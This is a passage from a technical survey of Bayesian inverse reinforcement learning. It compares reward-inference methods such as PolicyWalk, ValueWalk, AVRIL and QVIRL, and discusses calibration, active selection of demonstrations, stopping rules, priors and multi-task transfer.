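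The theorem allows the kernel to depend on the number of observations but not on their values. The 2011 algorithm learns its feature weights from the demonstrations, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover it, but those weights still wouldn't let it discover a sum. Giordano and colleagues also exclude methods that learn new features before applying a Gaussian process to them.

### How far the theorem is from three demonstrations

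The comparison between 1,000 and 4,600 observations shows only how the rates differ, because the proofs aren't informative about samples of that size. For ten inputs, the bound on the posterior mean holds from $n = 2 \times 12!$, about 958 million observations. Its constant factor is about 0.0000044, and with that included, the bound doesn't exceed $n^{-1/3}$ until $n$ passes about $10^{88}$. Constants in proofs are often very pessimistic, and a deep model could well be better long before then, but we can't tell when from the theorem.

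The guarantee for deep Gaussian processes is just as far from practical use. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber use a prior that covers all possible structures, because they don't assume the learner knows how the function is divided into pieces, and that penalises large structures very heavily. They prove that the posterior eventually settles on structures with at most $\log(2 \log n)$ nodes. A function of ten inputs has at least eleven nodes, counting the output, and $\log(2\log n)$ reaches 11 only when $n$ has about 13,000 digits. Knowing an upper limit on the size of the structure would avoid this condition. They call their analysis a proof of concept and say that the enormous number of structures and the restrictions on each layer make it hard to put into practice.

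The theorem shows that depth can help in principle, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the algorithm of Jin and colleagues. Unlike the method in the theorem, their model has one fixed structure, doesn't restrict the functions in each layer as the proof requires, and replaces most of the posterior with single values.

The theorem differs from inverse reinforcement learning most in what the learner observes. In the theorem, the learner observes a noisy value of the function at every point, whereas demonstrations show only actions. At the walker's fork, the theorem's kind of data would be ten noisy measurements of the difference in value between the two paths. With a noise standard deviation of 1, they would give a standard error of 0.32. Ten walks gave a standard error of 1.05, and it would take about 110 walks to match the ten measurements. Each walk also reveals only the difference between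 two paths, and a longer task combines the rewards of many states. No comparable theorem shows that a deep Gaussian process learns rewards from demonstrations faster than a single Gaussian process.

### When stacking goes wrong

Adding layers also has drawbacks. Suppose each layer has one latent feature and a squared exponential kernel with a variance and length-scale of 1. The slope of each layer at any point then has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the slope of the whole stack is the product of its layers' slopes. The typical size of the stack's slope, measured by the geometric mean, is 0.53 for one layer, 0.28 for two and 0.0017 for ten. The root-mean-square slope stays at 1, so the few steep places must be very steep. A deep stack therefore mostly produces functions that are nearly flat almost everywhere and jump in a few places. Using it as a prior over someone's preferences would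 mean assuming that most differences between situations hardly matter to them.

Rougher processes have a different problem, which is that composing them can make them rougher still. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber show an example in which one Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, is the input to another, and the result is visibly rougher than either. They note that composing Gaussian processes produces wild functions with a probability too large to ignore. To prevent this, they restrict each layer to functions that stay within fixed bounds and are close to sufficiently smooth functions. They compare this to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between the layers of a neural network. The restrictions need careful tuning, since loose ones slow learning and tight ones may exclude the true function.

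Jin and colleagues avoid most of these problems by using only two layers of Gaussian processes, but their model still has an ambiguity that no amount of data removes. Doubling every latent feature and the length-scale of the second layer leaves the reward unchanged. The latent features therefore have no meaningful scale, which limits what an observer can infer from any one of them. The objective can also have several peaks, as it can with neural networks.

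Width matters as well as depth. A neural network with random weights turns into an ordinary Gaussian process as all its hidden layers become very wide, however many layers it has. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber suggest that it would instead approach a deep Gaussian process if some of the layers stayed narrow. In the gravel example, the narrow layer would contain a single number, the amount of exposed mud. Representing everything the walker cares about with a few latent features lets one lane provide evidence about another, but it also makes the model wrong if the walker's preferences depend on more features than that.

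### Later uses

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) later applied deep Gaussian processes to a related problem, predicting the states that actions lead to. Uncertainty in these predictions can grow very large within a few steps. Inference is easier here than for rewards because the states are observed.

The closest later work on preferences replaces demonstrations with comparisons. Yang and Klabjan (2018), in *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes*, ask a person which of two options they prefer and use the answers to choose the next pair. They aim to find the person's favourite option with as few questions as possible. They tested the method on functions with several local peaks and on a public dataset of airline itineraries, and found it effective.

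Comparisons also make inference simpler. *DT-PBO* (2025), which learns preferences from pairs of options, gives a common model of the probability that someone prefers option $x$ to option $x'$:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } x') = \Phi\left(\frac{f(x) - f(x')}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the hidden value of each option, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the person's judgement, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. Each answer depends on only two hidden values, and under a single Gaussian process their difference is Gaussian. The average that variational inference needs is therefore a one-dimensional integral, which can be computed without solving a planning problem.

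A single Gaussian process may be enough when the questions are well chosen. Bıyık (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, aimed to avoid the same choice between rigid reward models and ones that need huge amounts of data. The method picks informative pairs of robot trajectories, asks people to compare them, and fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the answers. Simulations and a user study suggested that it learns expressive rewards efficiently. It still relies on features in which similar trajectories have similar values.

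Deep kernels are another way to learn features. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as a neural network that maps the inputs to a smaller set of latent features, followed by a Gaussian process that takes those features as its inputs. The network has to learn its weights from the same data, so a few demonstrations may not be enough to find good features. But the Gaussian process can keep a full distribution over its outputs. Jin and colleagues' model instead keeps a distribution over the latent features and a single value for each reward, so it can't show which rewards the demonstrations have left uncertain.

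## What does a full distribution over rewards add to a single best estimate?

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps the whole posterior over rewards, so an observer can see which rewards besides the best estimate are still plausible. Suppose a walker chooses a dry path over a muddy one three times, and the observer's prior on the value gap between the paths has a standard deviation of 1. The observer estimates that the dry path is worth 0.88 more to the walker. The posterior also includes a 12% chance that the walker prefers the muddy path, which a point estimate leaves out.

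Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the approach. They used soft choice with ordinary Q-values, so the posterior is

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,b)\right)}$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrated states and actions and $Q^*_R$ is the optimal Q-value under the reward $R$. With a single unknown gap, we can calculate this distribution by numerical integration. With a separate reward for each of 64 states, it has 64 dimensions, and there is no formula for its mean or its spread. Ramachandran and Amir therefore drew samples from it.

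### Sampling rewards

Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves through the possible rewards at random, in such a way that it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability:

1. Start with any reward and find the best policy for it.
2. Propose a slightly different reward.
3. Calculate the optimal Q-values for the proposed reward.
4. Multiply its prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations, and divide by the same product for the current reward.
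5. If this ratio is at least 1, move to the proposed reward. Otherwise, move there with a probability equal to the ratio.
6. Record the current reward and go back to step 2.

After three dry walks, for example, a proposal to move from a gap of 0.88 to a gap of 2 has a ratio of 0.39, so the algorithm accepts it 39% of the time.

The third step takes the most computation, because each proposed reward creates a new planning problem and approximating the posterior well may take thousands of samples. PolicyWalk reduces the work by keeping track of the best policy. While that policy stays the best, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards. When a proposal makes some other action better, the algorithm updates the old policy with a few planning steps instead of starting again.

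Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed to sample from the distribution over rewards grows roughly with the square of the number of states. But their proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. Demonstrations can then change the odds between two rewards only by a bounded factor, so the guarantee is of little use for large problems with informative demonstrations.

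### The mean and the peak

A posterior over rewards often has several peaks. In an example from Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper, an expert keeps choosing an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expert could be trying to reach any of the three, but an estimate that reports only the highest peak leaves out two of these explanations. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's original algorithm produces this kind of estimate. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the highest peak of a posterior whose prior favours rewards near zero.

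The posterior mean reward is a better basis for choosing a policy than the most probable reward. A fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the lowest expected loss. Suppose an unfamiliar lane has a 60% chance of a reward of 1 and a 40% chance of a reward of −4, and a paved road has a reward of 0. The lane's most probable reward is higher than the road's, but its mean reward is −1, so the road is the better choice on average.

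This theorem also means that an assistant that only has to maximize its average result can calculate the mean of the distribution and discard the rest. The spread matters if the assistant has to avoid bad outcomes, can ask for more demonstrations, or has to decide when to stop asking.

### From Q-values back to rewards

Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going the other way takes one step. Rearranging Bellman's recursion gives

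$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The dry path had a Q-value of −1.9 at the fork, and the only action at the stile had a Q-value of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for setting out on the dry path is therefore $-1.9 - 0.9 \times (-1) = -1$.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a sampler called ValueWalk on this shortcut. It proposes Q-values instead of rewards, uses them directly in the likelihood, and calculates the rewards only to look up their prior probability. (Because equal steps in Q-values aren't equal steps in rewards, an exact version also multiplies by a determinant, though leaving it out made little difference in practice.)

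Because no step requires solving a planning problem, the slope of the posterior is also easy to calculate. ValueWalk uses this slope in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the slope to propose rewards that are far from the current one but still probable. The table shows the time per effective sample, which accounts for the similarity between successive samples. The middle column shows PolicyWalk with the same improved proposals.

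| States in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is about 320 times faster than the original PolicyWalk. Better proposals account for a factor of 13, and avoiding the planning problem accounts for the remaining factor of 24. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods' samples on the smallest grid and found that the posteriors matched.

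For tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the weights of a function that outputs Q-values. This is much slower, and training took between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks.

### AVRIL's single set of Q-values

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used variational inference instead of sampling. Their method, AVRIL, trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, which define a Gaussian distribution $q$, and the other outputs Q-values. For each demonstrated step from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, training raises

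$$\underbrace{\log \pi_Q(a \mid s)}_{\text{fit to the actions}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\left(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\right)}_{\text{distance from the prior}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda \log q\left(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\right)}_{\text{link between rewards and Q-values}}$$

If AVRIL only fitted the actions, it would copy behaviour. The link makes the reward implied by the Q-values probable under $q$, and $\lambda$ sets the link's strength. AVRIL doesn't have to solve a planning problem, so it takes one to five minutes on the control tasks that take ValueWalk hours.

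Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to records of intensive-care patients. Each step was a day, and the actions were whether to use a ventilator and whether to give antibiotics. AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions more accurately than the methods they compared it with. The reward it inferred for ventilating a patient rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which is medically sensible, but the true reward is unknown, so the inferred reward can't be checked against it.

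AVRIL learns one set of Q-values, which implies exactly one reward. The distribution over rewards is tied to that reward, so it can be far too narrow. Its width also depends more on $\lambda$ than on the evidence. If the prior variance is 1 and the implied reward is 0, the variance that maximises the objective is $1-\lambda$, however many demonstrations there are.

A later test on a 3 by 3 grid shows how sensitive the result can be to $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the correct value was between 40 and 64. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it was almost zero in eight states, and at $\lambda = 0.1$, the distribution reverted to the prior.

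### QVIRL's distribution over Q-values

That test comes from Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, QVIRL, also uses variational inference but fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the Q-values themselves. In its neural version, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a set of latent features for each state and action. A kernel applied to the latent features gives the correlations between Q-values. The correlations matter because demonstrations can reveal the differences between Q-values while leaving each value very uncertain.

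Turning this distribution into one over rewards requires the highest Q-value in the next state, but the maximum of several Gaussian quantities isn't Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation from 1961 that takes the maximum of two quantities at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For two independent standard Gaussians, the replacement has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83.

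A second approximation averages the soft choice probabilities over the uncertain Q-values. If the gap between two actions' Q-values is exactly 2 and $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better action 88% of the time. If the gap is estimated at 2 with a standard deviation of 3, QVIRL's formula gives 74%. Uncertainty therefore makes the predictions less extreme, which helps limit overconfidence when there are few demonstrations.

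Training took between 2 and 15 minutes on a single processor core, except on the Atari games described below. QVIRL still partly shares AVRIL's tuning problem, because in continuous tasks someone has to choose how to weight fitting the actions against staying near the prior. On small grids, Bayes' rule determines that balance.

### Calibration on 100 random grids

A distribution is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so its 90% intervals should contain the true reward in about 90% of cases. Bajgar and colleagues tested the calibration of QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 8 by 8 grids, using 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference. The observer knew the transition probabilities and received five demonstrations of five steps each, which can cover at most 25 of the 64 states. The researchers gave AVRIL an advantage by choosing the $\lambda$ that worked best on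 ten separate grids.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Average log density of the true reward | Distance from ValueWalk's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | −2.43 | 0 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | −2.44 | 0.49 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −7.57 | 1.70 |

QVIRL's intervals were as wide as they should be, while AVRIL's missed the true reward nearly half the time.

An observer can have good coverage without having learned much. The researchers drew each state's reward from a Gaussian with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3 and used the same Gaussian as the methods' prior. An observer who ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have had 90% coverage, with an average log density of about −2.52. Five demonstrations raised the density at a typical state's true reward by only about 9%. The gain was small because most states never appeared in the demonstrations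 and because actions reveal differences between rewards better than the rewards themselves.

### Cautious policies

Even so, the posterior was good enough to support sensible decisions. The researchers derived two policies from each method's posterior. One maximises the average return, while the other is more cautious and maximises the average return over the worst tenth of the rewards in the posterior (the conditional value at risk). In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the optimal policy, both under the true reward. The last two columns score every policy on ValueWalk's posterior, where returns can exceed 100.

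| Policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst tenth of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

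The optimal policy scores badly in the last column because it crosses states that the observer knows nothing about. Those states are in fact fine, but the observer can't learn that from five demonstrations.

Caution itself helped little in these grids. It improved the worst tenth by 2.2 points for ValueWalk and 0.7 for QVIRL, both within the standard errors, and lowered QVIRL's true return by about 4 points. It helped AVRIL a lot, but only because AVRIL's ordinary policy was worse than moving at random. Caution should help more where a single mistake can do great harm, but these grids contained no rare disasters because every reward came from the same bell curve.

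In a smaller example, caution about an uncertain reward changes the route a policy takes. The observer knows the reward of every tile in a grid except one, which has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. A single demonstration goes from start to goal without revealing whether that tile is harmful. The quickest route to the goal from the bottom right corner crosses the tile. Under the mean reward, this route has a Q-value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. If the observer subtracts two standard deviations from every reward, the Q-value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the policy goes around. Levine and colleagues had suggested using the variance this way with their Gaussian process rewards.

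### Larger tasks

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. The ValueWalk study gave each method 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 expert trajectories. ValueWalk and AVRIL both came close to the expert's performance with 15, but ValueWalk needed fewer. With one trajectory, AVRIL's average log-probability for the expert's actions on new flights was about −10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.00005, even though there are only four actions to choose from.

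The QVIRL study compared QVIRL with AVRIL, plain copying of actions, and IQ-Learn, which learns a single set of soft Q-values. The tests used Lunar Lander and a simulated highway where the agent has to drive fast, keep right and avoid collisions.

| Task | QVIRL | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Expert-like with fewer than 15 trajectories | Expert-like with 15, varying more between runs |
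| Highway | Expert-like with fewer than 3 trajectories | Expert-like with 3, varying more between runs |

With only one trajectory to train on, QVIRL also predicted new expert actions well, while the other methods overfitted at first and caught up as the data grew. A full posterior therefore helps most when demonstrations are scarce and the posterior is widest.

QVIRL is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw images. Each method received 20 expert trajectories of two Atari games, and the table shows the average score.

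| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn, so keeping a distribution did little harm to play but didn't improve it. QVIRL's average log-probability for the expert's actions was by far the best in both Pong (−2.1) and Space Invaders (−5.2). But both games have six actions, so guessing at random would score −1.8, better than QVIRL in either game. The methods had learned to play well without learning which of several nearly equivalent actions the expert would take.

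### Choosing the next demonstration

An observer who knows what is still uncertain about the reward can ask for a demonstration that starts in a particular state, but choosing a good state is hard. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes how three earlier rules for choosing the starting state can go wrong.

- **Ask where the person's action probabilities are most uncertain (2009).** Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of either 5 or 7. The rule may ask about this state, although the second action is better in both cases.
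- **Ask where the current policy could lose the most (2018).** Suppose a choice between +2 and −2 leads to a choice between +10 and −10, and the observer doesn't know which action is which in either case. The possible loss is largest from the first state, because it includes the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking there lowers the average expected loss only from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking at the second state lowers it to 1.
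- **Ask where the person's actions are hardest to predict (2023).** In a "jail" state where no action has any effect, a soft chooser acts at random. The rule asks about the jail again and again and learns nothing.

PAC-EIG selects the demonstration expected to reveal most about the policy's remaining mistakes. For each state and alternative action, it considers whether the policy's choice is at least as good, slightly worse or clearly worse. It measures how much a demonstration would reveal by the expected fall in entropy over these three possibilities.

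"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if, given the posterior, the probability that it loses $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\delta$. Bajgar and colleagues prove that, until the policy meets the standard, there is always a state where one more demonstration is expected to provide at least a fixed amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the process has to end. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

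$$\frac{4 \ln 3 \; A^3 (A-1)^4 S^2}{\delta \left(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}$$

This is the first such guarantee for choosing demonstrations from an expert who makes mistakes, but its bound on the number of demonstrations is about 9 trillion for a 10 by 10 grid with five actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1. In the experiments on such grids, a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the standard after about 50 single-action demonstrations. The theorem is useful mainly because it rules out getting stuck forever, as happened with the jail.

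In a grid with a jail, PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. On 8 by 8 grids where a task could start anywhere, it did no better than the 2018 rule, whose flaw may therefore rarely matter in practice.

All these rules depend on the quality of the posterior. In the 2026 grid tests, requests based on QVIRL worked almost as well as those based on ValueWalk, while requests based on AVRIL stopped helping after the first ten. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL started from one trajectory and learned substantially faster when it picked the starting points for further ten-step demonstrations than when those points were random.

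### Knowing when to stop

A person teaching a robot also needs to know when it has seen enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to decide. They measure a policy's loss relative to that of a random policy:

$$\text{normalised loss} = \frac{V^{*} - V^{\pi}}{V^{*} - V^{\text{random}}}$$

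A score of 0 is optimal and a score of 1 is no better than acting at random. Nobody knows the true reward, so they calculate the score under each reward sampled from the posterior and take the 95th percentile. When that falls below a threshold chosen by the user, the robot has seen enough. To allow for having few samples, they use a slightly higher value than the percentile itself. With 100 samples, it is the second-highest loss instead of the sixth-highest. (This correction treats the samples as independent, which successive samples from a random walk are not.)

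An assistant that always takes the dry path has a normalised loss of 2 if the walker prefers mud and 0 otherwise. After three dry walks, the chance that the walker prefers mud is 12%, so the 95th percentile of the loss is 2 and the observer needs more evidence. The chance falls to 7% after four dry walks and 4% after five, so the fifth walk brings the 95th percentile down to 0 and is enough.

In simulations on a 5 by 5 grid, the estimated Bayesian upper bound on the loss came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and was almost always correct. Bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality need far more demonstrations. To limit the normalised loss to 0.1, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 1.6 million and Syed and Schapire's requires 3.7 million. Even limiting it to 0.5 takes at least 65,000. Much of this difference arises because the Hoeffding bounds hold for any reward in the class, while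 the Bayesian bound holds only on average over rewards drawn from the prior.

Trinh and colleagues also tested the rule with 11 people, who taught a simulated agent either a reward they were given or one they designed. The table shows the share of states where people had to demonstrate an action before each rule stopped.

| Stopping rule | Grid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of normalised loss below 0.3 | 22% | 25% |
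| Policy unchanged for three demonstrations | 45% | 69% |
| Policy matches held-out demonstrations | 64% | 60% |

The Bayesian rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations with people than in simulations, where the starting states were random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative examples. People also rated the resulting policies slightly higher than those from the other rules, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

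About 14% of their demonstrated actions were suboptimal on the grid and 8% in the driving task. In separate simulations, the rule stopped too early less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Letting the robot choose where to ask reduced the number of states needed by another 13%.

### The prior and the choice model

Bayes' rule guarantees calibration only if the true reward comes from the prior and the person chooses as the model assumes. The tests on 100 grids met both conditions by design, so they measured how closely each method approximates the exact posterior but couldn't measure how often an interval would contain an actual person's preferences.

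A prior that is too narrow is most harmful where there are no demonstrations. Suppose the true rewards have a standard deviation of 3 but the prior assumes 1. In a state about which the demonstrations provide no information, the 90% interval would contain the true reward only 42% of the time, even with a perfect sampler.

The prior also affects when the observer stops asking. Under the same 95% rule, correctly applied, an observer needs five dry walks if the prior on the value gap has a standard deviation of 1, but only two if the standard deviation is 10, because the wider prior puts more probability on strong preferences.

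In the larger tests, the researchers used knowledge of the task to set the prior. For Lunar Lander they chose a standard deviation of 50 to match the size of the game's rewards, and for each Atari game they combined several image kernels by hand. Ramachandran and Amir also recommend fitting the prior to the problem. For a planning task, they suggest a prior in which most states have low rewards and a few goals have high ones. Someone inferring a stranger's preferences has less knowledge on which to base a prior, although priors can also be learned from other tasks.

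More demonstrations correct a poor prior only about the aspects of the reward that behaviour reveals. In ValueWalk's 3 by 3 grid, the expert always heads for a final square that ends the task. That square may be valuable, or it may be mildly unpleasant but an escape from something worse. The posterior includes both explanations and shows that the squares' rewards are correlated, since the final square can be bad only if the others are bad too. More walks to the same square wouldn't show which explanation is right, so their relative probability would still depend on the prior.

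If the choice model is wrong, more data can make the observer more confident in a wrong estimate. These studies mostly gave the methods the same rationality coefficient that generated the demonstrations. Suppose the walker's true gap is 1.1 with $\beta = 2$, but the observer assumes $\beta = 1$ and so estimates a gap of 2.2. After ten walks, the true gap is about one standard error from the estimate and still plausible. After a hundred, it is more than three standard errors away, so the observer has almost ruled it out.

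## Can other tasks, other people and prior knowledge replace missing demonstrations?

An observer can also base the prior on other people. Suppose a newcomer moves into the walker's village, where the neighbours' value gaps average 2 in favour of the dry path, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An observer who uses the neighbours' distribution as the prior expects the newcomer to take the dry path about 87% of the time before seeing any walks. Three dry walks then raise the estimated gap only from 2 to 2.08, because the prior already made dry walks likely.

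The same prior slows learning if the newcomer enjoys mud. After three muddy walks, the estimate is still 1.4 in favour of the dry path, and it takes 16 muddy walks in a row to bring it down to zero. With a prior centred on zero, a single muddy walk would make the estimate negative. Information from other people or tasks can therefore replace demonstrations only to the extent that the new person or task resembles them.

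### Related tasks

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed information from related tasks by adding one term to maximum causal entropy inference. For each task $i$, their algorithm looks for the reward weights $\theta_i$ that maximise

$$\log P(\text{demonstrations of task } i \mid \theta_i) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta_i - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

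where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the weights across tasks, which the algorithm updates as it goes. The penalty acts as a Gaussian prior centred on the average task, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the prior narrower.

They tested it on a 9 by 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One simulated demonstrator liked silver, one liked gold and one liked both, but all three agreed about everything else. The algorithm received 1,000 trajectories for each of two demonstrators and between 1 and 100 for the third. It wasn't given the contents of the squares, so it had to learn a separate reward for each one.

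With two trajectories from the third demonstrator, it found a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and in the best run one was enough. Without the other tasks, the same method needed at least 50 trajectories even in its best run, and several runs still had a negative total reward after 100. (Gleave and Habryka put the single-task requirement at "hundreds", which is more than they tested.)

Without the one or two trajectories, the algorithm failed for the two demonstrators who liked only one metal, because it could learn from the other tasks to avoid lava but not which metal to look for. Treating all the demonstrations as one task also failed for these demonstrators, however many trajectories they supplied.

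The strength of the prior mattered most when there were few trajectories. Results were most consistent between runs at $\lambda = 0.1$. They varied a lot at $\lambda = 0.01$, and also at $\lambda = 1$, where the prior was probably strong enough to make them depend on quirks of the other tasks. With 20 trajectories, all these settings came close to optimal, so a poorly chosen strength only increased the number of demonstrations needed.

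This saves less work than it seems to if someone has to collect the other 2,000 trajectories first. All three tasks also used the same grid. The algorithm learned rewards for squares rather than for gold or lava, so what it learned would be useless in a grid with a different layout.

### Meta-learned rewards

Pulling weights towards an average makes less sense for a neural network, where a tiny change in one weight can transform the reward and a large change in another may do nothing. Gleave and Habryka therefore tried meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a few updates can adapt to any of the training tasks. Their algorithm trains on one task for several steps, moves the starting weights $\phi$ part of the way towards the result $\theta$, and repeats this with another task:

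$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha\,(\theta - \phi)$$

They combined this with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and tested it on a car in a valley with a flag on each side, one worth 100 and the other −100. When the good flag was always on the same side, learning from a single task already worked, so meta-learning had nothing to improve. When the side changed at random, the single-task method couldn't reliably find a good solution even with 100 trajectories. The meta-learned version failed too, because meta-learning can only speed up a method that already makes progress on each task.

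Other methods give each task a hidden variable and learn one reward function that takes this variable as an input. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) does this for large populations whose members respond to the group's average behaviour, and infers the variable from a single new trajectory. It assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, which *InterReal* (2026) lists as a premise of meta-learning in general. If the new task comes from a different distribution, the method still infers a value for the variable, so it may return the reward of a training task that only looks similar.

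### A shared part and a guiding part

Meta-learning a reward usually requires practice in the environment of every training task. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that this is often impractical. For example, someone may have recordings of robots cleaning many different rooms but no way to recreate the rooms. Their method, MPG, learns from the recordings and practises only on the new task. Its reward has two parts:

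$$\tilde R = \underbrace{d(s_t, a_t)}_{\text{shared across tasks}} + \;\lambda\,\underbrace{\left[p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\right]}_{\text{guidance}}$$

The shared part, $d$, is a classifier that takes a demonstration, a state and an action, and estimates the probability that the state and action come from an expert doing the demonstrated task. It is trained on demonstrations paired with steps from the same task as positive examples, and with steps from other tasks or the robot's own attempts as negative examples.

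The guiding part uses a function $p$ that estimates how many steps a state is from the nearest state an expert would visit. It is zero at the demonstrated states and can grow by only a fixed amount per step. With the settings Liu and Zhang used, the robot gets a reward of up to 0.1 for each step back towards expert behaviour. If $p$ is fixed and there is no discounting, this term is a case of potential shaping, so it helps a robot that has strayed to recover without changing which behaviour is best.

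The tests of MPG covered nine simulated tasks, including navigating a maze, stacking blocks and opening a door. The starting positions varied, and the objects also varied in most tasks. For each task, MPG received 2 to 25 demonstrations, plus 200 for each of three or ten related tasks.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| MPG | 81.2% |
| Copying actions, with pretraining on the related tasks | 40.7% |
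| Ho and Ermon's adversarial method | 35.9% |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on all tasks | 26.1% |
| Meta-learned reward | 11.0% |

MPG beat the best other method for each task by 24.7 percentage points on average. Liu and Zhang attribute the meta-learned reward's poor result to a fixed training budget that was too small for practice on so many tasks.

In block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four helped, but adding four more didn't. In lever pulling, extra related tasks made almost no difference. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG no longer had a clear advantage, as one would expect, since the method is meant to make up for missing data.

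The related demonstrations must come from the same kind of environment and the same robot, so MPG can't use recordings of a different machine or of a person's hands. MPG also learns the reward together with the robot's policy, so the reward can't be used to train a new policy from scratch.

### Pooling people with different preferences

Pooling demonstrations from several people gives the observer more data, but it assumes that they all want the same thing. Suppose one walker takes the dry path on nine of ten walks, and another takes the muddy path on nine of ten. Together they take each path ten times, so the pooled estimate of the gap in reward between the paths is zero. This estimate wrongly predicts that each walker is equally likely to take either path.

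A compromise is to share only what people have in common. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of drivers who want either the shortest route or the most scenic one. Its method infers reward weights separately for each group of demonstrators, but uses demonstrations from every group to identify the hard constraints that apply to everyone. These shared constraints would be wrong for a newcomer who has a permit to use a road that is closed to everyone else.

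Another approach is to sort demonstrators into groups with similar rewards. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* traces this to Babes and colleagues (2011), who alternated between assigning trajectories to groups and fitting a reward to each group. Researchers later used this method to find types of learners among students using tutoring software. Choi and Kim (2012) used a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a new group, so that the number of groups didn't have to be fixed in advance.

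Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, built on Choi and Kim's version. Their algorithm goes through the trajectories one at a time and reassigns each with probabilities proportional to

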